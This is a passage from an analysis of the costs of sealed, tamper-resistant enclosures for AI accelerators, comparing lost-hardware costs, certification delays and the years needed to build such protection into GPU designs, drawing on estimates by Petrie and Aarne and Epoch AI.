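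More expensive GPUs, however, raise the cost of losing one. If the sealed hardware cost $120,000 instead of $60,000, the high case would rise by $2,400 a year, while the cost of the casing would stay the same. The enclosure's parts cost little relative to the hardware, but that is a poor guide to the total cost.

The opposing view is that lost repairs and delay matter more than the cost of parts. Some support for it comes from Petrie and colleagues, who warn that GPUs fail often and that maintaining a shared enclosure securely could become very complicated. In both cases above, lost hardware costs roughly twice as much as the casing. That ratio depends on assumed fault rates, but they would have to be much lower for the casing to cost more. In the low case, the combined rate would have to fall below about 0.27% a year.

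Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the industry would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2% ordinarily, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level political support. The low case, at 2.5% of annual cost, is slightly too expensive for a voluntary purchase but well below the 5% limit under regulation. The high case exceeds even the 20% limit. Most of the gap between the two cases comes from how the owner uses the machine and from the repair rules, so a better casing alone wouldn't close it.

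Delay could cost more than any item in the table. A $108,000 slot written off over five years loses $1,800 in value a month, even when idle. Two weeks in a warehouse waiting for an enclosure costs about $830, as much as the low-case enclosure. A wait of 181 days, like the one on the certification list, would cost about $10,700, more than twice the price of the elaborate design.

An owner can avoid the cost of waiting for certification if the manufacturer certifies the design before the GPUs arrive. Certification applies to a design, so one certification could cover the whole fleet, and the process can overlap with the chip's development. This requires early cooperation from the chipmaker, which a third party that retrofits enclosures may not get. The third party also can't test the fit until the hardware is finished.

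Designing the protection into the accelerator takes the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding such changes to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the older GPUs would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier work, based on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI. The total is roughly four to eight years from the day the manufacturers start. The burden of this delay falls on whoever wanted the guarantee, not on the owner, because the unprotected accelerators keep running in the meantime.
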